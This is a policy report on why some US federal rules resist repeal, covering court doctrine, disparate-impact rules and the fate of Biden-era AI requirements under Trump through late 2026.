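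A rule with large measured benefits is much harder to repeal. Under Obama, EPA limited smoke from household wood stoves and heaters, and calculated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $3 billion to $7 billion. Trump's EPA twice proposed delaying parts of the rule but never finalized either proposal. Doing so would have meant defending the extra asthma and early deaths in its own figures. The Interior Department tried recalculating the benefits of its rule on wasted natural gas by counting only the climate damage that would occur inside the United States, but a court rejected that. A little over a quarter of the cases the government lost because of poor explanations were decided on costs and benefits. Davis Noll, citing work by the legal scholar Caroline Cecot, concludes that rules with a strong economic case stand up better to attempts at repeal.

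*Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, matters most when an agency argues that its old rule was illegal. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), written for the Center for Progressive Reform, covers 91 decisions from the 14 months after the ruling. Agencies' readings of the law prevailed in 57 percent of them.

| How the court saw the statute | Cases | Agency's reading upheld |
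|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had settled its meaning | 5 | 5 |
| Its meaning was clear | 19 | 4 |
| It was unclear, and best read as leaving the agency a choice | 18 | 16 |
| It was unclear, but had one best meaning | 49 | 27 |

These cases suggest how an agency should repeal a rule, though they are not about repeals. An agency does very well if it can say that Congress left it a choice and that it now chooses differently, though it must still give reasons under *State Farm* and *Fox*. It does badly if the judge finds that the statute plainly says something else. In a few cases judges also counted an agency's departure from its past practice against it, which is a risk when repealing a long-standing rule.

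The legal argument can make a repeal last longer, however. Under the old approach, an agency could switch between reasonable readings of an unclear law when the president changed. If a court now decides that the best reading forbids a rule, no later administration can bring that rule back unless Congress changes the law or a higher court disagrees. If the court decides the other way, the rule is safer than before. Legal Planet's *Environmental Rollbacks* (2025) attributes the second Trump administration's "go for broke" strategy partly to a wish to dismantle regulation permanently.

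*Loper Bright* also makes it easier for companies and states to challenge rules in court, so a rule can be struck down without being repealed. In *Loper Bright's First Six Months*, Craig (2025) found that lower courts struck down almost 84 percent of the new rules they reviewed in that period, though she thinks many would have been vulnerable without the decision.

How much deference courts must give agencies may matter less than lawyers suppose. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, used language models to classify court decisions from a collection of about 500,000 going back to 1875, and found no consistent link between how much deference the law required and how often agencies won. Agencies may become bolder when they expect deference, which would hide its effect. He also argues that judges are too busy to examine most cases afresh, and that when they care about the result, they can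 usually reach it under any doctrine. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favours smaller government, interprets the fall in agency wins as a sign that the ruling is working as the Court intended (*De Novo Review Is Working*, 2026).

### The record in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a count of court outcomes for the second Trump term that covers only rule repeals. The broader counts also include disputes over immigration, universities and the federal workforce. Bayles (2026), in *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals*, looked at more than 400 lawsuits and found that the administration lost nearly twice as often as it won, which is better than a 23 percent win rate but still poor.

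In Trump's second term, the government did better in higher courts. In May 2025 it lost 26 of 27 rulings in district courts, according to Legal Planet. ABA Journal's *Trump's appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor* (2026) describes a New York Times analysis of 2025 rulings, which found that about half of appellate decisions favored the administration and that appeals judges appointed by Trump voted for it 133 times and against it 12 times. At the Supreme Court, the administration won more than 75 percent of emergency rulings, which the justices make before full argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* (2026). Appeals had helped much less in Trump's first term. By March 2021, higher courts had reversed only 12 percent of the losses that the government appealed, with about half of the appeals still pending.

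An administration can avoid a rulemaking by asking a court to strike down the rule. When Republican-led states and business groups sued over the Biden administration's tighter limit on soot, the new administration sided with them and asked the judges to overturn the limit. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in June 2026, as Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports. The court rejected the argument that EPA had lacked the power to issue the rule (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*).

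In another shortcut, EPA tried to treat the waivers that let California set its own clean-air standards as rules that Congress could reject under the Congressional Review Act. A federal judge ruled against this and complained of "gamesmanship", according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves*.

The biggest change may come from the Supreme Court, which the administration has asked to decide whether judges may cancel agency rules nationwide, as Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports. Courts that find a repeal unlawful usually set it aside for everyone. If the justices end that practice, an agency could lose a case like *State Farm* and still apply its repeal to everyone who had not sued. A company that won a case against a rule would likewise get relief only for itself. In June 2025 the Court limited injunctions that protect people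 who are not part of a case, though the Washington Examiner's *Trump's historic year of Supreme Court victories* notes that lower courts have since issued broad orders through class actions and suits by states.

### Five things that help a rule to last

| Factor | Harder to remove | Easier to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A statute, or a regulation in force | Guidance, an executive order, or a regulation not yet in force |
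| Statutory command | Congress told the agency to act | Congress only allowed it to act |
| The agency's evidence | The record shows large, measured benefits | Nobody has measured the benefits, or they are small |
| Money already spent | Companies have paid to comply | Most of the cost is still to come |
| Organised beneficiaries | Somebody gains enough to pay for a lawsuit | The gains are spread thinly |

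A rule's legal form and whether a statute requires it probably matter most, because they determine whether an agency can repeal it alone. In 1981 Congress had not required passive restraints, so the agency could drop them if it explained why. From 1991 no explanation would have been enough, because a statute required them. Statutes also bind judges who might otherwise sympathise with the government. In 2020 three judges appointed by Trump ruled that the road-safety agency could not reverse an increase in penalties for breaking fuel economy standards, because the time Congress had allowed for reconsidering the increase had passed.

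Strong evidence for a rule makes its repeal harder to explain, but it does not protect the rule from the claim that the agency never had the power to issue it. Whether the agency had that power was the main test in the 2025 inventories.

The evidence on compliance spending is the thinnest of the five. A company that has already bought the equipment gains less from a repeal, and may not want its competitors to escape the same expense. The timing of past repeals fits this. The car makers had begun preparing for the restraint rule but had not yet spent most of the $1 billion, and the rules that Reagan's officials dropped most easily in 1981 had not taken effect. But those rules were also legally easier to drop, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Spending by ordinary people can also count, as a form of reliance under *Fox*.

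The insurers in *State Farm* are the clearest example of organised beneficiaries. They paid claims for injuries, so safer cars would save them money, and they already employed lawyers. New York's insurance regulator joined them, and a trade association for occupant protection and Mothers Against Drunk Drivers filed briefs in support. Without a challenger, even a badly reasoned repeal takes effect. When a rule's benefits are spread too thinly for any one group to sue, state governments often do so instead, as California did over natural gas. A challenger is harder to find when the rule guards against a rare catastrophe, because nobody has yet suffered the injury it is meant to prevent.

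How long a repeal lasts also depends on how early in a presidency the agency finishes it. When Biden took office, many of the Trump administration's appeals were still undecided. His Justice Department could decline to appeal, drop the cases or ask the courts to pause them, and Davis Noll notes that it began to do so. If an agency finishes a repeal in its president's last year, the next administration may be unwilling to defend it in its first serious court case.

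## Why have some discrimination rules been easy to remove and others not?

The second Trump administration tried to remove disparate impact from all federal law, and how far it got depended mostly on the legal text behind each rule. Trump ended the affirmative action duties of federal contractors by executive order on his second day in office. The Justice Department deleted its disparate impact rules on federal funding in December 2025, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau repealed the lending version in April 2026. The housing rule was apparently still on the books that December. Congress wrote the employment version into a statute, so no agency can repeal it. These differences matter less to people with a complaint, though, because agencies had mostly stopped pursuing such cases before the texts changed.

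### One idea on five legal bases

The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had no evidence that people who met them did the jobs better. The justices held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, prohibited the requirements even if the company had not intended to discriminate.

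In such a case, the claimant must first show that a practice has unequal results. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, but the claimant can still win by pointing to a less harmful practice that would work as well. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 give a rough test for the first step, called the four-fifths rule. If a company hires 50 of the 100 men who apply and 30 of the 100 women, the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's. A ratio below 80 percent generally counts as evidence of an adverse effect. An employer can run the same check on hiring software without knowing how the software reaches its decisions.

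| Area | Basis of disparate impact | Who can bring a case | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991 | The government and workers | Statute unchanged, federal enforcement over |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015, plus a federal rule | The government and private parties | Rule under proposal for removal |
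| Lending | A regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The government and borrowers | Final repeal, with a lawsuit against it |
| Federal funding | Agencies' regulations under Title VI | The government only | Several agencies' provisions gone |
| Federal contracts | An executive order of 1965 | The government only | Order gone |

Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces disparate-impact liability in employment from *Griggs* to the 1991 amendment, which Congress passed after the Supreme Court had made disparate-impact cases harder to win. The Fair Housing Act has no comparable passage, but the Court held in 2015, by 5 votes to 4, that it allows disparate-impact claims. The Court has never decided whether such claims are allowed in lending, where an "effects test" came from Regulation B, which implements the 1974 credit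 statute.

Title VI, the part of the 1964 act that covers anyone who receives federal money, gave rules against discriminatory effects the weakest basis of the four civil rights statutes. Agencies' regulations had referred to "effects" since December 1964, but the statute does not. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, so private people could not sue under the regulations. The Court assumed that the regulations were valid without deciding the point, and left their enforcement to the government.

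### The contractor order

Lyndon Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of 1965 required federal contractors to avoid discrimination and take affirmative action. The Labor Department later added numerical hiring goals and checked contractors' figures for unequal effects. Any later president could have revoked the order without Congress, but it lasted for 59 years.

The most serious attempt to weaken Executive Order 11246 before 2025 came in Reagan's second term. In 1985 his attorney general, Edwin Meese, pressed for a new order that would have stopped the Labor Department from requiring numerical goals. The labour secretary, William Brock, opposed him, as did many members of Congress from both parties. The National Association of Manufacturers also supported the existing programme. Many large companies had been setting goals for more than a decade, and the goals gave them some defence against accusations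 of discrimination. Reagan never signed the new order.

This is better evidence than the car rules provide that companies sometimes defend a rule they have already paid to follow. But their support protected the order only as long as the president cared what they thought. Six Republican presidents, including Trump in his first term, left the order in force. Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025.

Some of the duties enforced by the Labor Department's contractor office survived the revocation. Contractors' duties towards disabled workers and veterans continued because they come from statutes. DirectEmployers (2026) points out that the record-keeping duties in the Uniform Guidelines also survived, since they rest on Title VII. The same office had applied all of these rules to the same companies, but only those that depended on an executive order ended at once.

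A later president could sign Johnson's order again just as quickly, although companies might take years to rebuild their programmes. Meanwhile, Trump's order of 26 March 2026 put a new duty on contractors not to engage in "racially discriminatory" activity connected with diversity programmes. According to Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*, 19 states and Washington, D.C. have sued to block it.

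### Executive Order 14281

On 23 April 2025, Trump signed an order to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It gave the attorney general 30 days to report every federal regulation, guidance document and order that imposed such liability, with steps for repealing or amending each one. The order selected rules for this list by legal theory, regardless of their cost. It also required the attorney general to report on state laws that imposed such liability, several months before the administration began opposing Colorado's AI law.

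Several of the order's steps did not have to wait for the inventory. It told agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation to the extent that it includes disparate-impact liability. It had officials re-examine pending cases, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* complains that the order pushed them to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions already won. It also withdrew the presidential approvals that Johnson and Richard Nixon had given to the Justice Department's Title VI regulations in 1966 and 1973. Title VI is unusual in requiring such approval. It is unclear whether withdrawing approval decades later has any legal effect, and the department went on to repeal the provisions by rule anyway.

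The administration's main objection is to the incentives that disparate-impact theory creates. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that the theory requires "race-oriented policies and practices to rebalance outcomes along racial lines". An employer or lender who fears a lawsuit over unequal figures can avoid one by treating individuals differently by race to even out the figures.

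New Haven, Connecticut, did something close to this. The city threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored well enough for the open posts, and officials said they feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them. The incentive is therefore real, but it is much harder to say how often employers act on it, and the Justice Department did not try to measure this. When it repealed its Title VI provisions, it said that it did not track which of its investigations concerned disparate impact alone and that limited data made the costs and benefits hard to quantify.

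Defenders of the doctrine reply that it removes barriers that serve no purpose. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, quoted in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), describes its target as "an unjust and unnecessary barrier that excludes folks on the basis of race". An employer or school can keep a barrier if it shows that the barrier is needed. The White House summary leaves out this defence when it describes the doctrine as treating unequal outcomes as a sign of unlawful discrimination. Defenders add that discrimination is not always explicit, and that a test requiring proof of intent will miss people who hide their intent.

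The administration accepts part of this second point. The Department of Justice (2025) wrote that agencies and private claimants could still use unequal outcomes as evidence of intent to discriminate. A later opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, would allow liability where the effects support "a strong inference of intentional discrimination", according to Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

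That would help a worker whose employer was covering something up. It would do nothing about a rule like Duke Power's if the company had adopted it out of habit, and probably little about a hiring model that had learned to favour applicants from certain postcodes without anyone intending it. The dispute over AI systems is largely about whether the law should reach cases like these. Officials have not been entirely consistent. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that in July 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, advised organisations that receive federal money to evaluate the racial impact of seemingly neutral criteria. Five months later her department told them they were not liable for such impacts.

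### Federal funding: repeal without comment

The Justice Department published its Title VI repeal on 10 December 2025, effective the same day, without first proposing the change or taking comments. It relied on an exception in the procedural statute for rules on "loans, grants, benefits, or contracts", which is broader than the good-cause exception because an agency can use it without an emergency. One precedent the department cited was the August 1981 suspension of guidelines on disabled people's access to public transport, a subject on the first Reagan list.

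The department was careful in other ways. It gave legal, constitutional and policy reasons for the repeal and said each was enough on its own, so a court that rejected one would still have to address the others. It considered keeping disparate impact for some education or housing cases and explained why it would not. It also asked whether anyone relied on the provisions, which agencies have to do under *FCC v. Fox*.

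The department argued that there could not be much reliance because enforcement had been "minimal and sporadic" since *Sandoval*. The figures partly support this. The department had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews of all kinds in fiscal 2020 to 2024, compared with 21,600 awards over about four years. But it also cited the April 2025 order directing agencies to stop giving these cases priority. If an administration can reduce reliance by announcing that it won't enforce a rule, it can easily avoid the requirement to consider reliance.

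Other agencies had copied the same 1964 model, so each had its own provisions to repeal. The Energy Department rescinded its disparate-impact guidance in 2025, according to ABC News. The Transportation Department announced its repeal in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed on 23 July. The Department of Health and Human Services did so a day later, according to *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a notice from LeadingAge for providers of care for older people. Both departments also skipped public comment, and their changes took effect immediately.

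At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a court acted instead. A federal judge in Louisiana vacated EPA disparate-impact regulations and permanently barred the agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain Title VI disparate-impact requirements against entities in that state (Dickerson, 2026, *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*).

Nobody appears to have sued over the Justice Department's repeal, although the groups that might object are well organised. Sixty civil rights and education organisations signed a letter condemning the Education Department's version. The groups probably haven't sued because their legal prospects are poor. A court might well reject the Justice Department's use of the grants exception, but the department could then take comments and repeal the provisions again. *Sandoval* had already put the regulations in doubt, and a lawsuit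 would also risk a lasting ruling, under *Loper Bright*, that Title VI has never allowed them.

### Lending: repeal with comment, and a lawsuit

The consumer bureau took the slower route. It proposed its changes to Regulation B in November 2025 and published the final rule on 22 April 2026, a day short of a year after Trump's order, with an effective date of 21 July. The bureau made very few changes after the comment period, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The final rule removed the effects test, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

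The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C. on 27 May. Their complaint, NFHA (2026), argues that the bureau's reading of the credit statute contradicts fifty years of consistent practice by Congress, agencies and courts. Two of the plaintiffs are companies. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) identifies them as BLDS, which sells statistical analysis to banks and government bodies, and SolasAI, which develops software. Such firms presumably lose work if lenders stop checking their models for unequal effects. The insurers in *State Farm* also had money at stake, but here the rule itself had created part of the market for the companies' services.

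The case could go either way. Long practice supports the plaintiffs, and judges no longer have to defer to the bureau. But the statute does not explicitly include an effects test, and the Supreme Court has never held that it contains one. Whichever side wins, the ruling could bind later administrations too.

Lenders are still subject to the doctrine in the meantime. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep their own strict rules. The Federal Trade Commission, which also polices some lenders, has sided with the administration. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the agency gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, arguing that they exceed its authority.

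### Housing: the rule that keeps changing

The housing department, HUD, has issued three final rules on disparate impact since 2013. The first set out who must prove what at each step of a case (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). Insurance associations challenged it in court almost immediately, and their case was still going when the Supreme Court accepted the disparate impact theory in 2015.

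In 2020, under Trump, HUD replaced its 2013 test with one much harder for claimants to meet. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the new version in October, just before it was due to take effect, because HUD had not adequately justified the changes. Under Biden, HUD restored the 2013 test in 2023. On 14 January 2026, the department proposed to remove the rule and leave the standards to the courts. Comments closed on 13 February, and HUD does not seem to have published a final repeal.

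The delay may have a legal cause. The rule binds private landlords, mortgage lenders and insurers, most of whom receive no federal grants, so HUD could hardly use the exception that let the Justice Department skip public comment. HUD had also lost in court once for explaining itself poorly.

Even a successful repeal would achieve less than the repeals under Title VI. The 2015 decision interprets the statute, so tenants and fair-housing groups could still sue. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that they would lose the written test. Courts would have to work out for themselves which claims succeed. Results would probably vary more between regions, and a small fair-housing group would find it harder to predict whether a case was worth bringing.

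According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), which is written for landlords, HUD said it would give priority to claims of intentional discrimination and revoked guidance that it considered inconsistent with the statute. As a result, the federal government was barely enforcing the rule by the time HUD proposed to repeal it.

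### Employment: a statute without an enforcer

Employment should be the safest of the five areas, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) was among the first agencies to stop work on disparate impact. In September 2025 it directed staff to close all pending charges based on the theory (Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie, 2025, *Justice Department Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*). It did this more than two months before the first repeal under Title VI, although Title VII had not changed.

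The EEOC began removing its documents later. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, at the request of the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines and related guidance "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", according to Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice "Declares" EEOC's Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*. Three weeks later the commission rescinded two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The Guidelines went to the White House for review that month, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

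The plan for the Guidelines treats their binding and advisory parts differently. Under Title VII, Congress let the commission make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as the EEOC acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory statement. The four-fifths rule and most of the rest of the Guidelines are therefore advice. Constangy's *The Big Ten* lists a final rule to rescind the Guidelines, with no earlier proposal, and a separate proposed rule for the record-keeping duties attached to them.

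The Guidelines outlasted many other targets, which is odd if they were only advice. Part of the reason is that Trump removed two commissioners in January 2025, which left the EEOC without enough members to vote on such matters until that October. The Guidelines also belong jointly to four federal agencies, an arrangement that by 2001 had already kept officials in talks for years. Around the middle of 2026, OIRA renewed its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping while the commission was planning to abolish that record-keeping.

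Workers can still sue. The Justice Department opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes. Former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer who takes it as permission to stop checking for unequal effects could lose a private case. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes companies that are unsure whether to keep testing their hiring tools.

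But a worker acting alone can't easily replace the commission. A rejected applicant rarely knows who else applied or how they fared. The EEOC can demand those records during an investigation, while the applicant normally has to file a lawsuit first. The commission may also collect less evidence. On 9 June 2026, OIRA cleared its proposal to end the reports on the race and sex of staff that large employers have filed since 1966, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Rescission of Data Collection Leaves White House Review* (2026). Without those reports or the applicant records, workers would keep their statutory right, but few could prove a case.

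### Which factors explain the differences

Legal form predicts the order of the formal repeals well. The executive order went first, then the regulations backed only by an agency, then a regulation under a statute whose meaning is in dispute. The rule supported by the Supreme Court's reading of the statute has lasted longer, and the statute is intact. The Guidelines are the main exception, since as guidance they would have been expected to go early.

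All of these rules had organised supporters, so having them does not explain much about why some were easier to remove than others. Supporters sued over lending, where the law gave them a reasonable chance, but apparently did not challenge the Justice Department's repeal. Measured benefits also played almost no part, because neither side had good numbers and officials attacked the rules as unlawful. Money already spent helped protect the contractor order in 1985 and may be helping to protect the lending rules a little now.

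None of these factors did much to stop agencies from leaving rules unenforced. Non-enforcement required no rulemaking, gave opponents little to challenge, and was as easy for employment rules as for federal funding rules. It is easier to reverse than a repeal, since a new EEOC chair could take up disparate-impact charges again within weeks. That will usually be too late for people whose charges the commission closed in 2025, because Title VII gives them 90 days to file a lawsuit after the agency notifies them of their right to sue.

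States can fill part of the gap. NFHA (2026) welcomed guidance from 14 state attorneys general, who said in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare.

The remaining threat to all these rules, including the statute, is a constitutional ruling. The Supreme Court has agreed to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a dispute over school admissions, and its decision could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. A narrow decision might change only what claimants in admissions cases have to prove. If the justices instead held that liability for unequal effects violates equal protection, neither Congress nor the states could restore it by passing a law.

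## What happened to federal AI requirements after January 2025?

Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on artificial intelligence on his first day back in office. By the summer of 2026 his administration was reviewing advanced AI models before their release, and had briefly forced one company to take two models off the market. The parts of Biden's programme that dealt with discrimination did not come back. The safety and discrimination parts had both rested on an executive order and on documents that agencies wrote under it, so legal form explains little here, though it explains much about the disparate-impact rules. The safety work lasted better mainly because officials came to see powerful models as a national security problem.

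### What Biden's order set up

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required more than 100 agency actions (Estrada, *Artificial Authority*, 2025), but only a few put duties on AI developers. The order (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defence, to demand reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control.

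The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The smallest cluster covered by the rule could perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days at full speed. This part of the order did not require models to pass any test, so a company that reported alarming results could still release its model.

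The other safety work was voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, wrote testing guidelines, and Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to work with the institute, which planned to suggest "potential safety improvements to their models", according to a news report carried by longform.social.

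Biden made "advancing equity and civil rights" one of the order's eight guiding principles. He told the Labor Department to write guidance on discrimination for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department, HUD, to do the same for tenant screening and housing adverts. The order's definition of red-teaming also covers both safety and discrimination, because it includes "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

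Two memoranda from the budget office, M-24-10 and M-24-18, set rules for how the federal government used and bought AI. M-24-10 put extra duties on agencies when a system could affect people's safety or rights. If a system could affect rights, agencies had to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it.

| What agencies did under Biden's order | Main concern | Position in early December 2026 |
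|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Safety | Ended; a proposed permanent rule lapsed |
| AI Safety Institute | Safety | Kept, under its third name |
| Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board | Safety | Ended |
| Memoranda on agencies' own use of AI | Both | Rewritten, without the separate duty on discrimination |
| Guidance on AI in contractors' hiring | Discrimination | Ended |
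| Guidance on AI in tenant screening and housing adverts | Discrimination | Apparently withdrawn |

### The revocation and the inventory

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, through a line in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's orders, according to the notes to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. People often attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which followed three days later. Trump did so himself in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his December 2025 order on state AI laws.

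The revocation did not undo what agencies had already done, so Trump also ordered an inventory of those actions. Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) required the president's science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any action that conflicted with the new policy or might obstruct it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and grant all available exemptions in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda. The order did not require anyone to publish the results of the review.

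The new policy was to sustain American "global AI dominance" for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". An official who wanted to keep a programme for testing whether models help with cyberattacks could cite national security. A defender of the hiring guidance had no such argument, and the order's opening section called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The inventory therefore favoured security requirements over discrimination requirements before the review began.

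The reporting duty, the one binding federal duty on frontier AI developers, lasted about a year. Commerce began collecting reports early in 2024, and that September it proposed a regulation to make reporting regular. The comment period closed in October, but the department had not issued a final rule when Trump took office, and none seems to have followed. Because a proposed rule isn't binding, Trump's officials did not have to repeal it or defend a repeal in court.

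The budget office kept more of the requirements in its memoranda. In April 2025 it replaced the memoranda with M-25-21 and M-25-22, which merged the two categories into "high-impact AI", meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies still have to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, keep people in charge and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system. Effects on civil rights can still make a system high-impact, but agencies no longer have a separate duty to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

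The office rewrote the memoranda instead of cancelling them partly because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires it to issue such guidance and keep it up to date. The act also lists ways of reducing discriminatory impact among the subjects to cover, so a later director could restore the duty by memorandum and cite the statute. The memoranda cover only the government's own systems, though, and most agency uses of AI have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

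The guidance on discrimination had no such support. The Labor Department's paper explained how contractors' duties under Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order applied to hiring software, and Trump revoked Johnson's order a day after revoking Biden's. HUD seems to have withdrawn its papers in 2025 along with its other fair-housing guidance.

At first the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, also looked vulnerable. In March 2025 NIST sent its outside research partners a revised agreement that dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it was seeking and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but much of its work continued. It remained AI companies' main government contact for testing, and Lutnick told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological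 weapons.

### The Action Plan and "woke AI"

*America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered, came out on 23 July 2025 and recommended more than 90 federal actions. Estrada describes the first group as an attack on red tape, in which the budget office would work with every agency to find rules that "unduly burden AI innovation" and revise or repeal them.

The plan supported safety much more than that language suggests. It recommended that CAISI test frontier models for national security risks, that the government pay for research on how models work and how to control them, and that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. But these all relied on federal money or companies' cooperation, and none put a new duty on AI developers. On discrimination, the plan mainly recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity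 and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use, along with references to misinformation and climate change.

On the same day, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It lets agencies buy only language models that are truthful and not built to favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example. Contracts must include these terms, and a vendor that breaks them may have to pay for removing its product.

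Trump's order added a requirement while his administration was cutting others, and it redefined bias. Under Biden's guidance, a system was biased if it treated some groups worse when screening job applicants or tenants. Trump's order is mostly about what chatbots tell their users. A hiring tool that rejected far more women than men would not violate either of the order's principles for that reason alone, so the order did not replace the discrimination guidance that had been withdrawn.

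### The request for rules that hold back AI

In September 2025 the White House science office asked the public to name federal rules that hinder the development or use of AI. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) describes this as the first of the AI Action Plan's red-tape measures to go ahead. OIRA had used the same method in 2001, and the same kinds of organisation could be expected to reply. The law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) had already advised companies that such requests would give them "an opportunity to influence the details".

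The science office was especially interested in rules that assume a human being does the work, such as requirements for human supervision or for particular records. These include old regulations on medicine, finance and transport, most written without AI in mind. Very few rules on catastrophic risk could be nominated, because no federal regulation in force was directed at developers on that subject. Rules on fair lending and hiring were easier to nominate, since they already applied to the software that banks and employers use. The office does not seem to have published a list of the rules it accepted, as OIRA did, so it is hard to say which nominations, if any, led to a repeal.

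### Testing returns in 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki, *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026*, 2026). Officials were by then arguing over how much further to go. An early draft of a new executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

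Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, is much less demanding. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to an advanced model before they share it with "trusted partners", whom the developers and the government choose together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The threshold is also narrower than Biden's definition, since it has no separate test for biological weapons or for models that escape human control.

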